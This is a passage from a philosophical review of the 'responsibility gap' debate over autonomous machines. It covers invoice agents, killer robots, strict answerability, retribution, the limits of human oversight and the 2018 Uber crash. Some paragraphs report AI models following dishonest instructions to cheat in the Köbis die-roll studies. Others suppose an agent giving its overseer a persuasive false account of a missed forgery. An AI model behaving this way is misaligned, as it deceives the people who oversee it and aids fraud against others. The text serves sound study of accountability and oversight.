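Simpson and Müller offer a way to tell when a risk was reasonable. Engineers design things to a required degree of reliability, which they call the "tolerance level". This level depends on how valuable the system is, how much a more reliable version would cost, how bad a failure would be, and who would suffer from it. A bridge, for example, might have to stand for 100 years, in temperatures from −20 to 50 °C, carrying vehicles of up to 5 tons.

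If the bridge falls down, the standard helps to identify who is responsible. It may be the driver who took a 7-ton truck across, or the engineer who put too much sand in the concrete, probably along with the official who inspected it. If the engineer met the legal standard and had no reason to suspect that it was too lax, the public is plausibly responsible. But if the bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, and a stronger bridge would have been a waste of money, Simpson and Müller say there may be no one responsible.

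Some standards apply only to large numbers of cases. Simpson and Müller suppose that no more than 1 in 1,000 people who take the malaria drug Mefloquine should have hallucinations. One patient's hallucinations cannot show whether the drug meets that standard. Likewise, suppose it is reasonable for the invoice agent to pay one forgery per 100,000 invoices. At 1,000 invoices a day, that is one forgery every 100 days. If the agent pays its first forgery after six months, there is no reason to think that anyone did a bad job, but if it pays five in a month, someone probably did.

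Simpson and Müller hold that the drug's manufacturer is responsible for the hallucinations, since it sells a product it knows can cause serious harm, and that it may owe compensation. But it isn't blameworthy if the drug meets the required standard, because nobody is to blame for failing to do more than morality requires. They call this a "blameworthiness gap" and say it can arise even with fairly simple machines, such as the automated elevator in Matthias's own example. On their account, Matthias was right that the elevator's manufacturer doesn't deserve blame for the executive's half-hour wait, provided the elevator was reliable enough, but wrong to infer that nobody was responsible.

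Simpson and Müller also argue that killer robots may meet an acceptable standard without being perfect, though the stakes are much higher. One objection is that an army with robots protects its own soldiers by exposing foreign civilians to a danger they never agreed to and don't benefit from, which it seems only perfection could justify. They reply that this danger should be compared with the danger civilians already face from human armies. A dam exposes the villagers below it to a new risk, but they are better off if it is less likely to drown them than the floods it prevents would be.

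Simpson and Müller illustrate the point with numbers, building on an example by the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that about 40 of them will die. One policy would cut this to 11 deaths, but only by raising the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000, which seems unfair to that million. Another would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for everyone else, so ten people would die and nobody would be in more danger than before. Simpson and Müller think good enough robots would be like the second policy, with soldiers gaining the most and civilians gaining something. They require the robots to be less dangerous to civilians than a human army and as safe as technology allows. If robots that meet both conditions kill a civilian, it is possible that no one is to blame.

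These critics of Sparrow accept that machines can kill people without anyone deserving blame. They say less about what the remaining responsibility consists of, apart from compensation. It is also unclear why the drug company is responsible for a rare side effect when the engineer is not responsible for a rare collapse, since both knew these could happen. Perhaps the difference is that the flood destroyed the bridge, whereas the drug itself did the harm. In that case, the invoice agent is more like the drug, because it failed under ordinary conditions.

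### Flexible practices

Daniel Tigard thinks the debate takes too narrow a view of responsibility. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he denies that technology has created a gap. He therefore opposes both the pessimists who want to scale back or suspend the use of AI because of the gap and the optimists who want to bridge it. He argues that practices of holding people responsible are dynamic. They already accommodate an enormous range of individuals and include several different responses, such as asking people for their reasons and holding them to account.

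Oimann and Tollon connect this argument to P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson held that to be responsible just is to be someone toward whom others properly feel attitudes such as resentment. This reversed the traditional view, on which people must first find out whether someone is responsible, for instance by asking what she controlled, and only then hold her responsible. If Strawson is right, a new technology may change how people hold one another responsible, but it cannot uncover a missing fact about who is responsible.

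The standard objection is that even if a flexible practice lets people find someone to hold responsible, they can be wrong to hold that person responsible. Oimann and Tollon point out that young children would not become morally responsible just because most people began to hold them so. Followers of Strawson usually reply that resentment also has to be fitting. That raises the question of whether it is fitting to resent the manager for a payment she took reasonable steps to prevent. If the answer depends on what she could control and foresee, the gap returns; otherwise, Tigard needs to explain what it depends on.

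Oimann and Tollon also found that the people who deny the gap do so for incompatible reasons. Himmelreich thinks responsibility depends on control and that commanders have enough of it, while Tigard thinks control doesn't settle whether someone is responsible. If either is right about what responsibility is, the other's argument fails, so their agreement that there is no gap is weaker evidence than it seems.

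### Answerable without fault

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, explains in detail what responsibility without blame could be. He argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. By responsibility he means answerability, which he thinks can be "strict", meaning that it doesn't require any fault. A person is strictly answerable for a harm if she meets two conditions:

- She caused the harm or contributed to causing it.
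- She had a duty to guard against harm of that type.

These conditions are sufficient for answerability, and someone can meet both even after doing everything their duty required. Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over and kills a child, though he was not negligent and could not have foreseen the accident. He still caused the child's death, and like all drivers he had a duty to guard against hitting people. Kiener concludes that the child's parents have a right to ask him to account for what happened, and that he has a duty to answer, even though he might only be able to say that he did his best and it was not enough.

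This differs from strict liability, which makes no allowance for care. The driver must explain himself, but he can escape blame by showing that he was careful.

Kiener's argument for this begins with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today but fails to do it, that same reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologizing. Kiener applies this to the duty to guard against harm. Once the driver has hit the child, he can no longer prevent the accident, so he should do the next best thing. He must not shrug it off as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, because that would disrespect the parents and hurt them further. By answering their questions, he acknowledges what he did and reassures them that he took their child's life seriously. Kiener presents strict answerability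 as the best explanation of what the driver owes them, but says the argument is not conclusive.

Other philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their own judgment, and the accident doesn't reflect the driver's. But the parents seem to have a claim on the driver that they don't have on a passenger in the lorry. Kiener can explain that difference. Saying that the driver should talk to the parents out of kindness, not because he is responsible, doesn't explain it, because the passenger could also be kind to them.

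Kiener then turns to machines. Carol designs software that makes a self-driving car speed up when its sensors detect a clear road. The software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in the fog for clear conditions. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted fuel-efficient tires that grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tires would have caused the crash alone. Kiener says that Carol and Dan are both answerable, because each contributed to the crash and had a duty to guard against crashes.

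They are also answerable for the whole crash. When two people each fire a bullet, and it takes both to kill the victim, neither has caused a separate part of the death. Kiener allows that someone who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be right to question her first. A person who would have caused the harm but didn't is not answerable for it. If Dan's settings make the car speed up, only Dan has to answer, even if a fault in Carol's backup system would otherwise have done the same.

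By this standard, many people are answerable for paying the forged invoice. The engineers who built the agent, the manager who bought it and the staff who wrote its rules all contributed to the payment, and all had a duty to guard against bad payments. Kiener thinks this creates a dilemma, because it isn't practical to hold all of them answerable, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. He suggests that someone could solve this by volunteering to answer.

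If premise 1 means that no one is answerable, Kiener makes a good case that it is false for ordinary mistakes, but his argument has weak spots. His second condition covers the kinds of harm that people normally associate with an activity. It is not clear that anyone at the firm had a duty to guard against the agent reporting an honest supplier to the police, so the harms that are a problem for tracing are also a problem for his argument.

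The other weakness is that the firm's owners can get an answer about the decision to use the agent, but nobody can justify the decision the agent made. The manager can explain why she bought it and how she checked it, but neither she nor anyone else can say why it paid this invoice. The lorry driver, by contrast, can tell the parents what he saw and did. Kiener says that an answer doesn't have to be a detailed explanation, but a clerk who had approved the payment could have given her reasons.

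### A gap or an accident?

Suppose everyone took due care, the risk was reasonable, and several people are answerable for the payment but none is to blame. If the lack of someone to blame is a responsibility gap, a weaker version of premise 1 still holds. But if the payment was simply an accident, there is no gap for restricting autonomy to close.

The usual test is to ask whether we would blame a human who had done the same thing. If the forgery had been perfect, a careful clerk would also have paid the invoice, and nobody would have blamed her. The agent's payment would likewise have been an accident. But in the original case the bank details didn't match, and a clerk who missed that would have borne some blame. Because the agent missed it instead, nobody does. The lorry driver's accident is different because no human or machine did anything that would count as a fault.

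However, the test also finds responsibility gaps in ordinary mechanical failures. Railways used to employ brakemen to stop trains by hand, and a brakeman who fell asleep was to blame for the crash that followed. If a properly maintained air brake fails, a human who failed in the same way might have been at fault, but nobody thinks the crash leaves a responsibility gap. When a machine takes over a job, some of the ways people could be negligent disappear, and so do the grounds for blaming them. Defenders of premise 1 need to explain why an invoice agent is more like the clerk than like the brake.

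They could say that, unlike a brake, the agent reads documents and decides what to do. This is Sparrow's idea that the machine is the author of its choices, and it would give them a reason to think that more than an accident happened. Matthias's reasons, that the machine learns and that nobody can predict it, seem weaker here, because people also can't predict which well-maintained brake will fail.

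Champagne argues in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that responsibility gaps are inherently undesirable, just as calamities are. If he is right, calling the payment a gap implies that it is bad that no one is to blame, which is hard to show when the firm was careful and the loss was $40,000. "Accident" seems the better word, as long as it doesn't excuse the firm from explaining itself.

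### Does answerability settle Sparrow's question?

Sparrow asked about war crimes, which are much more serious than a lost payment. *Punishing Robots* takes "responsible" in his argument to mean liable to punishment. On that reading, Kiener answers a different question, because a court could not convict a commander merely for being strictly answerable.

Kiener's account does address part of Sparrow's concern for the relatives of people killed in war. The relatives could demand answers from the commander, the engineers and the officials who approved the weapon. If those answers showed that someone had been negligent, blame and perhaps a trial would be appropriate.

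If the answers showed no fault, Kiener would say that the relatives do not also need someone to blame. He argues that a gap exists only where responsibility is absent and people need it. He thinks fair practices of answering for harm would maintain trust and encourage care, so he challenges his opponents to say what blame would add. Sparrow could reply that it would add justice. If a human pilot had bombed the surrendering soldiers, their families would want more than an explanation from her. But she would have deserved punishment for what she did. It does not follow that somebody else deserves it when a machine drops the bomb, and putting a blameless commander on trial would not do the families justice.

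*Punishing Robots* grants Sparrow that neither programmers nor commanders are responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does, but argues that retribution is the only purpose of punishment that can't be achieved with a robot. People can stop a dangerous robot by switching it off and reform it by reprogramming it. They can also deter it, without making it suffer, by giving it orders under which killing a civilian would make its mission likely to fail. The paper doubts that retribution matters enough to rule out weapons that could save lives. So Sparrow may well be right that nobody would deserve punishment for some killings by autonomous weapons. Whether that is bad enough to justify a ban is a question for premise 3.

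### Responsibility as a reason for restraint

Denying premise 1 can support limits on autonomous machines, even though it might seem to remove an obstacle to them. If a deployer is responsible because she released something she could not control, she should ask beforehand whether she ought to release it. On Porter's account, she is to blame if her purpose did not justify the risk, so in that case she has a duty not to deploy the machine.

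The US Navy's Captor, a mine that entered service in the late 1970s, released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine. The Navy claimed the mine could distinguish Soviet attack submarines from other vessels, but every such system makes mistakes. Schieman says commanders were therefore responsible for using it only when and where the danger to civilian ships was low. In general, he thinks the less a machine understands about morality, the more narrowly people should restrict its use. He compares this to the way the law gives teenagers some adult freedoms but withholds others until they are more mature.

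His other naval example is an autonomy limit in the full sense. Aegis, a system that defends ships against aircraft and missiles, can fire without human approval. The Navy generally allows this only as a last resort at close range, when a person has no time to react and the system is less likely to mistake an airliner for a missile. Against more distant threats, Aegis recommends targets and a human decides. Schieman supports this policy but denies that there is any responsibility gap. He thinks those who want to delegate a decision to a machine should have to show that the machine can make it in those circumstances.

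Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, goes further. Drawing on collective moral responsibility, he argues for prohibiting weapons that leave humans out of the loop altogether, while allowing some that a human supervises. Simpson and Müller prefer regulation to a ban, but they too would forbid any robot that endangered civilians more than a human army does.

Unlike the limit in the gap argument, these limits follow from the claim that someone *would* be responsible for the harm and has no right to risk it. They therefore depend on how large the risk is and what it is for, and only indirectly on how autonomous the machine is. The firm could let its agent pay small invoices without approval, since the losses would be small and fall mostly on the firm. A hospital might have to withdraw a much less autonomous machine if it sometimes recommended fatal doses that doctors were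 unlikely to catch.

Schieman expects responsibility to make people cautious, because those who will have to answer for a weapon have a strong incentive not to overestimate it. The strength of that incentive depends on the consequences they face if something goes wrong. A commander who could go to prison has a stronger reason to be careful than a manager who will only have to explain herself. The manager still has some reason to take care, or at least to keep records showing that she did.

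## How bad is it if no one is responsible?

Suppose that some harms caused by machines leave nobody to blame, as the forged invoice seems to. The firm has lost $40,000, which is bad. According to premise 3 of the gap argument, it is also bad that no one is responsible for the loss. Philosophers who accept this premise disagree about why that is bad, and others think it isn't.

### Four kinds of gap

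Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, each with its own cost. In a culpability gap, a harm was avoidable but nobody deserves blame. They describe a partly automated car whose behavior depends on its driver, its manufacturer, two software companies, several regulators and data from other drivers. If it crashes, each of them may truthfully say they could not have predicted it. Blame ordinarily expresses the victims' anger, reinforces shared rules and discourages people from repeating the harm. When no one deserves it, victims may feel helpless, and the public may come to doubt that anyone can put wrongs right.

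In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own actions to one another. A doctor who relies on an AI system may be unable to give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis, and the system's designers may not know them either. The patient goes without an explanation even if the diagnosis is correct. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that people take more care when they expect others to ask for their reasons.

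A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain their decisions to the public. In a traditional benefits office, a case worker had some discretion over each claim, and the claimant could ask her about her decision. When software handles the claims, much of that discretion passes to programmers and data analysts. Many of them work for private companies, which voters cannot remove and which may refuse to disclose how their systems work, so the public loses democratic oversight of the decisions.

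The last kind, the active responsibility gap, can exist before anything has gone wrong. It occurs when the people who build or use a system don't recognize their duties, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfill them, and so don't take the care that might prevent a harm. An executive may sincerely believe that her job is to make customers' lives more comfortable and that their privacy is someone else's concern. Soldiers may know the laws of war but have too little training on a new weapon to obey them under pressure.

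The forged invoice case involves a culpability gap and a partial moral accountability gap, since no one can explain why the agent missed the mismatch. But the firm did take care, and it doesn't owe the public an explanation of how it pays its bills. If a welfare office's AI agent had wrongly refused someone's claim, the claimant would probably mind having no explanation more than having no one to blame.

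Limiting autonomy is poorly suited to preventing the losses that seem most serious. Outsourcing and trade secrets can prevent officials from explaining even a very simple program, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that ordinary bureaucracies and systems that do not learn also produce responsibility gaps. They also accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable. But the gap argument usually starts from the claim that no one is culpable, so its defenders need to show that a lack of culpability is bad in itself or has bad effects.

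### The desire to punish

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argues that having no one responsible for harm caused by robots will have bad effects. When someone gets hurt, people look for a wrongdoer who deserves to suffer for it. Danaher cites evidence that every human society punishes, that people in experiments punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they base the severity of punishment more on how blameworthy the offender is than on how well it will deter others. Robots will cause more and more harm, but they can't deserve punishment. Danaher thinks their makers usually won't deserve it either, because retribution requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. He calls the mismatch between the desire to punish and the absence of anyone who deserves it a "retribution gap".

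Danaher concedes that a believer in retribution could be untroubled by this, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. The danger is in what people do when they can't satisfy their desire for retribution. They may find a scapegoat, or manufacturers may encourage them to blame the robot. They may also lose trust in courts that never convict anyone, and take the law into their own hands. Danaher also says retribution gaps would give critics of retribution a chance to promote other approaches to crime, which is bad only if those critics are wrong. He says he isn't objecting to autonomous robots.

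In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) tested how people assign responsibility in Sparrow's example of the bombing of surrendering soldiers. They recruited 398 people online and kept 307 (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany) after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or weren't native speakers. Participants read that a general had sent out an aircraft whose pilot bombed the soldiers. The pilot was an experienced human in one version and an AI system capable of making its own decisions in the other. They rated the wrongness of the bombing from 1 to 7, and then the causal and moral responsibility of the pilot and the general.

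Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong in both versions (*p* = 0.207 for the difference), and their answers varied only slightly between countries. Kneer and Christen also found that people were quite willing to hold the AI system itself morally responsible and partly excused the humans involved.

These results support Danaher's worry about misplaced blame, though in a different way from scapegoating. If people readily blame the machine, a careless general may receive too little blame. But the questions were about wrongness and responsibility, not punishment, so the answers do not show how strongly people wanted anyone to suffer. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021) studied punishment directly and found that participants wanted to punish AI systems and robots for legal offenses, even though they doubted that this would deter anyone or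 achieve retribution. Participants were also unwilling to let machines own assets, which a machine would need in order to pay damages.

Surveys of this kind cannot show that the desire for a culprit deserves to be satisfied. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that retributive intuitions cannot justify punishment when there is no clear candidate for blame. He compares them to implicit biases, which people have a responsibility to manage. If he is right, the surveys give courts a reason to explain their decisions well and to protect innocent engineers from angry victims. They would be a reason to limit autonomy only if someone would really be at fault under the limit, because otherwise it would just create scapegoats.

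### Do gaps make people careless?

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) challenges anyone troubled by these gaps to say when they occur and why they matter. He imagines an engineer who sends out a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted what it would do, but she is obviously to blame. Königs concludes that a gap can occur only when nobody acted carelessly or maliciously.

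He can therefore answer the common fear that gaps will remove people's reasons to be careful. Careless people still face blame, a duty to compensate the victims and the threat of punishment, all of which discourage carelessness. Only people who took proper care are excused when there is a gap, which doesn't weaken anyone's incentive to take care and may even strengthen it.

The reply works for genuine gaps, but it assumes that people can tell who took proper care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that engineers have settled standards for bridges, while people still dispute whether anyone can set similar standards for AI. Also, since nobody can work out why the invoice agent missed the mismatch, it might be hard to tell whether a firm had skipped its weekly reviews, particularly if it kept poor records. A firm that had skipped them would be to blame, but it could pretend there was a responsibility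 gap.

There is good evidence that people take advantage of machines in a related way. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more money for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others had a machine do it. They instructed the machine by writing explicit rules about what to report for each roll, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a dial somewhere between maximizing accuracy and maximizing profit.

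The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reported that about 95% of people were honest when they did the task themselves. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules, but only 12–16% were when they could set a goal with the dial. The vaguer methods increased cheating whether or not people had chosen to delegate, so a preference for delegating among dishonest people can't be the whole explanation. In further experiments, participants gave instructions in ordinary language to AI models or to other people. Köbis and colleagues found that the machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions, although participants did not always ask the machines to cheat more. Explicitly prohibiting cheating at the particular task reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

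None of this cheating created a responsibility gap. Someone who turned the dial to "profit" in a task where only lying could increase profit knew well enough what she was asking for, so she is to blame by Königs's standard. The studies also did not compare people who faced blame with people who did not. But they show that many people will cheat when they can get the benefit without spelling out what they want. Similarly, a manager could tell an agent to "keep supplier costs down" and not ask why so many suppliers were complaining about short payments.

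The results point to a narrower remedy than a general limit on autonomy. Companies could insist on explicit instructions, keep a record of them and forbid the obvious ways to cheat. This would reduce autonomy somewhat, since a system given rules has less freedom to choose its actions than one given only a goal. But it wouldn't require anyone to approve each action.

### Can someone accept a gap and not mind?

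Königs concludes that responsibility gaps may exist but needn't concern people too much. Champagne, who compares the gaps to calamities, replies that this position is incoherent. If Matthias had called the gap "the responsibility problem", nobody could have accepted that it exists while denying that it is a problem.

Königs anticipated this in a footnote. He says that if gaps are bad by definition, then his claim is that there are no responsibility gaps. Champagne would count that as progress, but it makes little difference to the gap argument. There would still be harms for which no one is to blame, and defenders of the argument would still have to show that this is bad, though they would have to do so earlier, when defending premise 1.

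Champagne also argues, without relying on definitions, that if being able to assign responsibility is good, then being unable to assign it is bad. But although it is good that the police can catch arsonists, their arresting no one after a fire is bad only if there was an arsonist to catch, not if lightning caused the fire.

A stronger reply to Königs would be that carelessness does go unpunished when machines are truly autonomous. Champagne holds that no human decision causes what such a robot does, so it makes no difference whether the Taliban or Disney built it. If that were true, even a careless manufacturer could escape blame for its robots' crimes. But it would be reckless to release a machine whose behavior didn't depend on how carefully people designed it, and Champagne agrees that people can refuse to release one. The invoice agent's behavior does depend on its design, since better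 training and testing would make it less likely to pay forged invoices.

Even if every responsibility gap is a problem, it might be a small one. Champagne says a gap is at the very least a problem in the way the mind-body problem is, but a philosophical puzzle is no basis for a law. He adds that gaps are more urgent than the mind-body problem because people get hurt when robots misbehave. Those injuries would be bad even if someone were to blame, though, so they don't show how much worse it is when no one is.

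### Could a gap be a good thing?

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, went further than Königs and argued that people should welcome some gaps. His argument is about tragic choices, in which obligations conflict and any decision leaves something to regret. A doctor who has time to save only one of two patients has a duty to both, and saving one doesn't cancel what she owed the other. Some people cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there is no real conflict. Others choose and live with the guilt and blame, or hand the choice to someone else.

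Handing a tragic choice to another person only moves the burden. Social media companies, for example, employ moderators to look at disturbing posts so that users don't have to. Today's machines feel no distress, so a machine could make a tragic choice without anyone suffering for it. But this works only if people don't insist on finding a human to blame.

One objection is that whoever delegates the choice is responsible for delegating it. Danaher replies that delegating can be entirely justified even when the choice has no good answer, as when two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field take their dispute to an arbitrator. He recognizes that managers might use machines to disguise their own bad decisions. As safeguards, he proposes open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice and social insurance for people who suffer unexpected harm.

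The argument covers only harms that result from tragic choices. Paying a forged invoice isn't a tragic choice, because there was no good reason to pay it. Danaher's view also has a drawback for public choices. He suggests that it may sometimes be better for a system to conceal how it balances competing values, so that people don't have to confront the trade-off. But one of his main examples is dividing money between hospitals, and patients who lose out have a strong claim to know why. A health service could instead publish the system's priorities and agree that nobody deserves blame for a reasonable balance. That would spare the managers much of the burden without creating a public accountability gap.

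Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) find some value in responsibility gaps even when there is no dilemma and nobody feels distressed. In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, they imagine a government that can use either clerks or an AI system to decide who receives a benefit. Both make the same kinds of errors equally often. When a clerk wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant goes without the money and the clerk is responsible for the wrong. Being responsible is bad for the clerk, who may feel guilty or lose her job.

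Munch and colleagues think that being a wrongdoer is bad for a clerk even if no one ever finds out. Suppose Anna and Dora have both died in a fight that one of them started, and only Anna's parent will ever see the evidence of who started it. The parent would still hope that it wasn't Anna. If the AI system handles the claims, just as many claimants lose out, but no clerk becomes a wrongdoer. That is some reason to prefer the AI system, though Munch and colleagues accept that other reasons may outweigh it.

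One objection is that the clerks would also lose the chance to do good by deciding correctly. Munch and colleagues reply that avoiding wrongdoing often matters more. Suppose a fair decision about a job applicant counts as +10 and a racially prejudiced one as −10. Two fair decisions would then be as good as three fair ones and one prejudiced one, since both add up to 20, but most people would prefer to have made the two fair decisions.

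But the clerk seems worse off because she was careless or prejudiced. Replacing her with a machine helps her by removing the opportunity for that fault, and the resulting responsibility gap is only a side effect. If she had made an honest mistake because of misleading information, she would have little to feel guilty about, so the machine would spare her less. Still, the example undermines the assumption that a harm is always worse when no one is to blame. If a machine pays a bad invoice that a careless clerk would otherwise have paid, the firm loses the same amount and one fewer person has done wrong.

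### One hundred harms or sixty?

Suppose human operators cause 100 harms a year, and someone is responsible for each. An autonomous system doing the same work would cause 60, and no one would be responsible for 20 of them. Keeping the human operators would avoid those 20 responsibility gaps but cause 40 more harms.

If each harm counts as 1 and having no culprit makes a harm worse by *g*, the humans' total is 100 and the system's is 60 + 20*g*. The humans are the better choice only if *g* is greater than 2. If the harms are deaths, one death with nobody to blame would have to be worse than three deaths with somebody to blame. If they are forged invoices for $40,000 each, the firm would have to be willing to lose another $80,000 per invoice to have a culprit.

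That is very hard to believe, even from a victim's point of view. Suppose a hospital treats 100,000 patients a year and the harms are fatal overdoses. Keeping its human operators would raise each patient's risk of a fatal overdose from 6 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000, but would remove a 2 in 10,000 chance of dying from an overdose for which no one was to blame. Few patients would want that. Sparrow's claim that enemies are owed a responsible person does not easily justify the extra deaths either. Königs replies that saving even one life is obviously more important than showing respect by giving up autonomous weapons.

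If Munch and colleagues are right, *g* must be even larger. Let *w* be how bad it is for one person to be responsible for a wrong, and suppose each culprit is responsible for one harm. The humans' total becomes 100 + 100*w*, and the system's becomes 60 + 40*w* + 20*g*. The humans are preferable only if *g* is greater than 2 + 3*w*.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to the general idea that fewer deaths make responsibility gaps unimportant, because it neglects individual rights and fairness. The total number of deaths does leave out who is harmed. If the system's 60 victims were pedestrians who had previously been safe, using the system might well be unfair. But responsibility gaps would not cause that unfairness, since finding a culprit for every death would not make the pedestrians any safer.

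Someone could instead say that it is wrong to create a gap, however many harms this prevents. Such views often distinguish doing harm from merely allowing it. That distinction is little help here, because the hospital employs the staff as well as using the machine, and it can't claim that it merely allows the deaths its careless staff cause. If it refused the machine, it would accept 40 more deaths a year so that every bereaved family had someone to blame.

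Gaps could change which option is better if the harm totals were closer or more of the system's harms lacked a culprit. If the humans caused only 61 harms, *g* would need to be just over 0.05 to favor them, so even a slight preference for having a culprit could be enough. If the humans caused 100 harms and none of the system's 60 had a culprit, *g* would need to be greater than about 0.67. A person who thinks it is somewhat worse to be harmed when no one is to blame could therefore reasonably favor human operators in some cases, but not when using them means 40 more harms and only 20 fewer gaps.

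## Does requiring human approval produce a responsible person?

The most common limit on a system's autonomy is a rule that a person must approve its actions or be able to stop it. The gap argument works only if such a rule satisfies the closure premise, so that someone is responsible whenever the system causes harm. Whether the overseer can be that person depends on what she can know and do.

The clerk who must approve all 1,000 invoices in an eight-hour shift has 28.8 seconds for each, or 25.2 if she takes an hour of breaks. If a proper check takes two minutes, she can do 240 in the full eight hours. If she chose those at random and approved the rest unread, she would have a 24% chance of checking the forged invoice.

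The clerk partly meets the control condition, because she can click "reject". The epistemic condition is harder to meet, even if her screen shows the bank details next to the supplier's record. She would then have plenty of time to notice a mismatch on any one invoice. But she has to check 1,000 invoices a day and may go months between forgeries, and few people could stay alert for that long.

She is to blame if she approved the forgery unread because she wanted to go home early, but not if she was working as carefully as the pace allowed. Even then, she might be responsible because she accepted an impossible job, but if she told her manager it was impossible, the manager is at fault for relying on the check despite knowing it wouldn't work.

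This is a strange way to close a responsibility gap. In the original story, the manager was careful and nobody was to blame. Under the approval rule, someone is to blame only because the manager has now been careless.

### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

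- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access:** she understands enough about the situation to recognize a risk and know what would avert it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide what to do and then do it. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
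- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, and no conflicting interest stops her from trying.

Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for dealing with the risk. An effective overseer is therefore a responsible person who also has the right intentions. For example, a clerk who takes a bribe to approve a forgery is responsible but is not an effective overseer.

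This means that every effective overseer is responsible, which seems to help the closure premise, but the harms that a well-meaning overseer fails to prevent tend to be ones for which she isn't responsible. An overseer who can avert a risk, knows how, is in command of herself and wants to avert it will usually succeed, so when an overseer fails to prevent a harm, one of these four conditions was probably not met. She is responsible if it was her intentions, but by the same definition she is not if it was one of the other three.

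An approval rule does sometimes produce a responsible person. The conditions for responsibility come in degrees, and a clerk who had enough time and information but still made a careless mistake would be to blame for it. How often this happens depends on how often overseers could have caught the mistakes they miss.

### Do overseers catch mistakes?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies require.

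One problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Studies have found that this bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. People also reject good advice. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and so detained more people.

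Green cites experiments in which explanations, a popular remedy, led people to trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. AI agents can produce a fluent explanation for almost anything, so an agent that missed a mismatch in the bank details might still give the clerk a persuasive account of why the invoice looked sound.

Most of Green's evidence concerns risk scores and facial recognition, so it may not apply to the oversight of newer systems. But some of the difficulties may well get worse as systems improve. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is especially likely when a machine is reliable, because people can then rationally turn their attention to other tasks. A clerk also gets almost no practice at finding errors if the agent they oversee is wrong twice a year rather than once a day.

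Some machines are also useful because they notice things people can't. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin gives the example of a program that finds tumors from pixel patterns invisible to the human eye. A doctor who has to verify its findings by looking at the same image is in much the same position as Sparrow's fighter pilot, who could not check the computer's icons.

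According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the effectiveness of oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. An approval rule guarantees that someone clicks to approve, but it doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

Green concludes that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, they should improve it or stop using it. That might mean less automation, but the reason would be the algorithm's poor performance, regardless of who is responsible for its mistakes.

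### The Uber crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving software and employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

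| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The software recognizes an emergency but holds off braking for one second, without alerting Vasquez |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
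| 0.2 | The car sounds its first warning and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Whenever the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms, and relied on the driver to respond to real hazards. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, according to Volvo's simulations.

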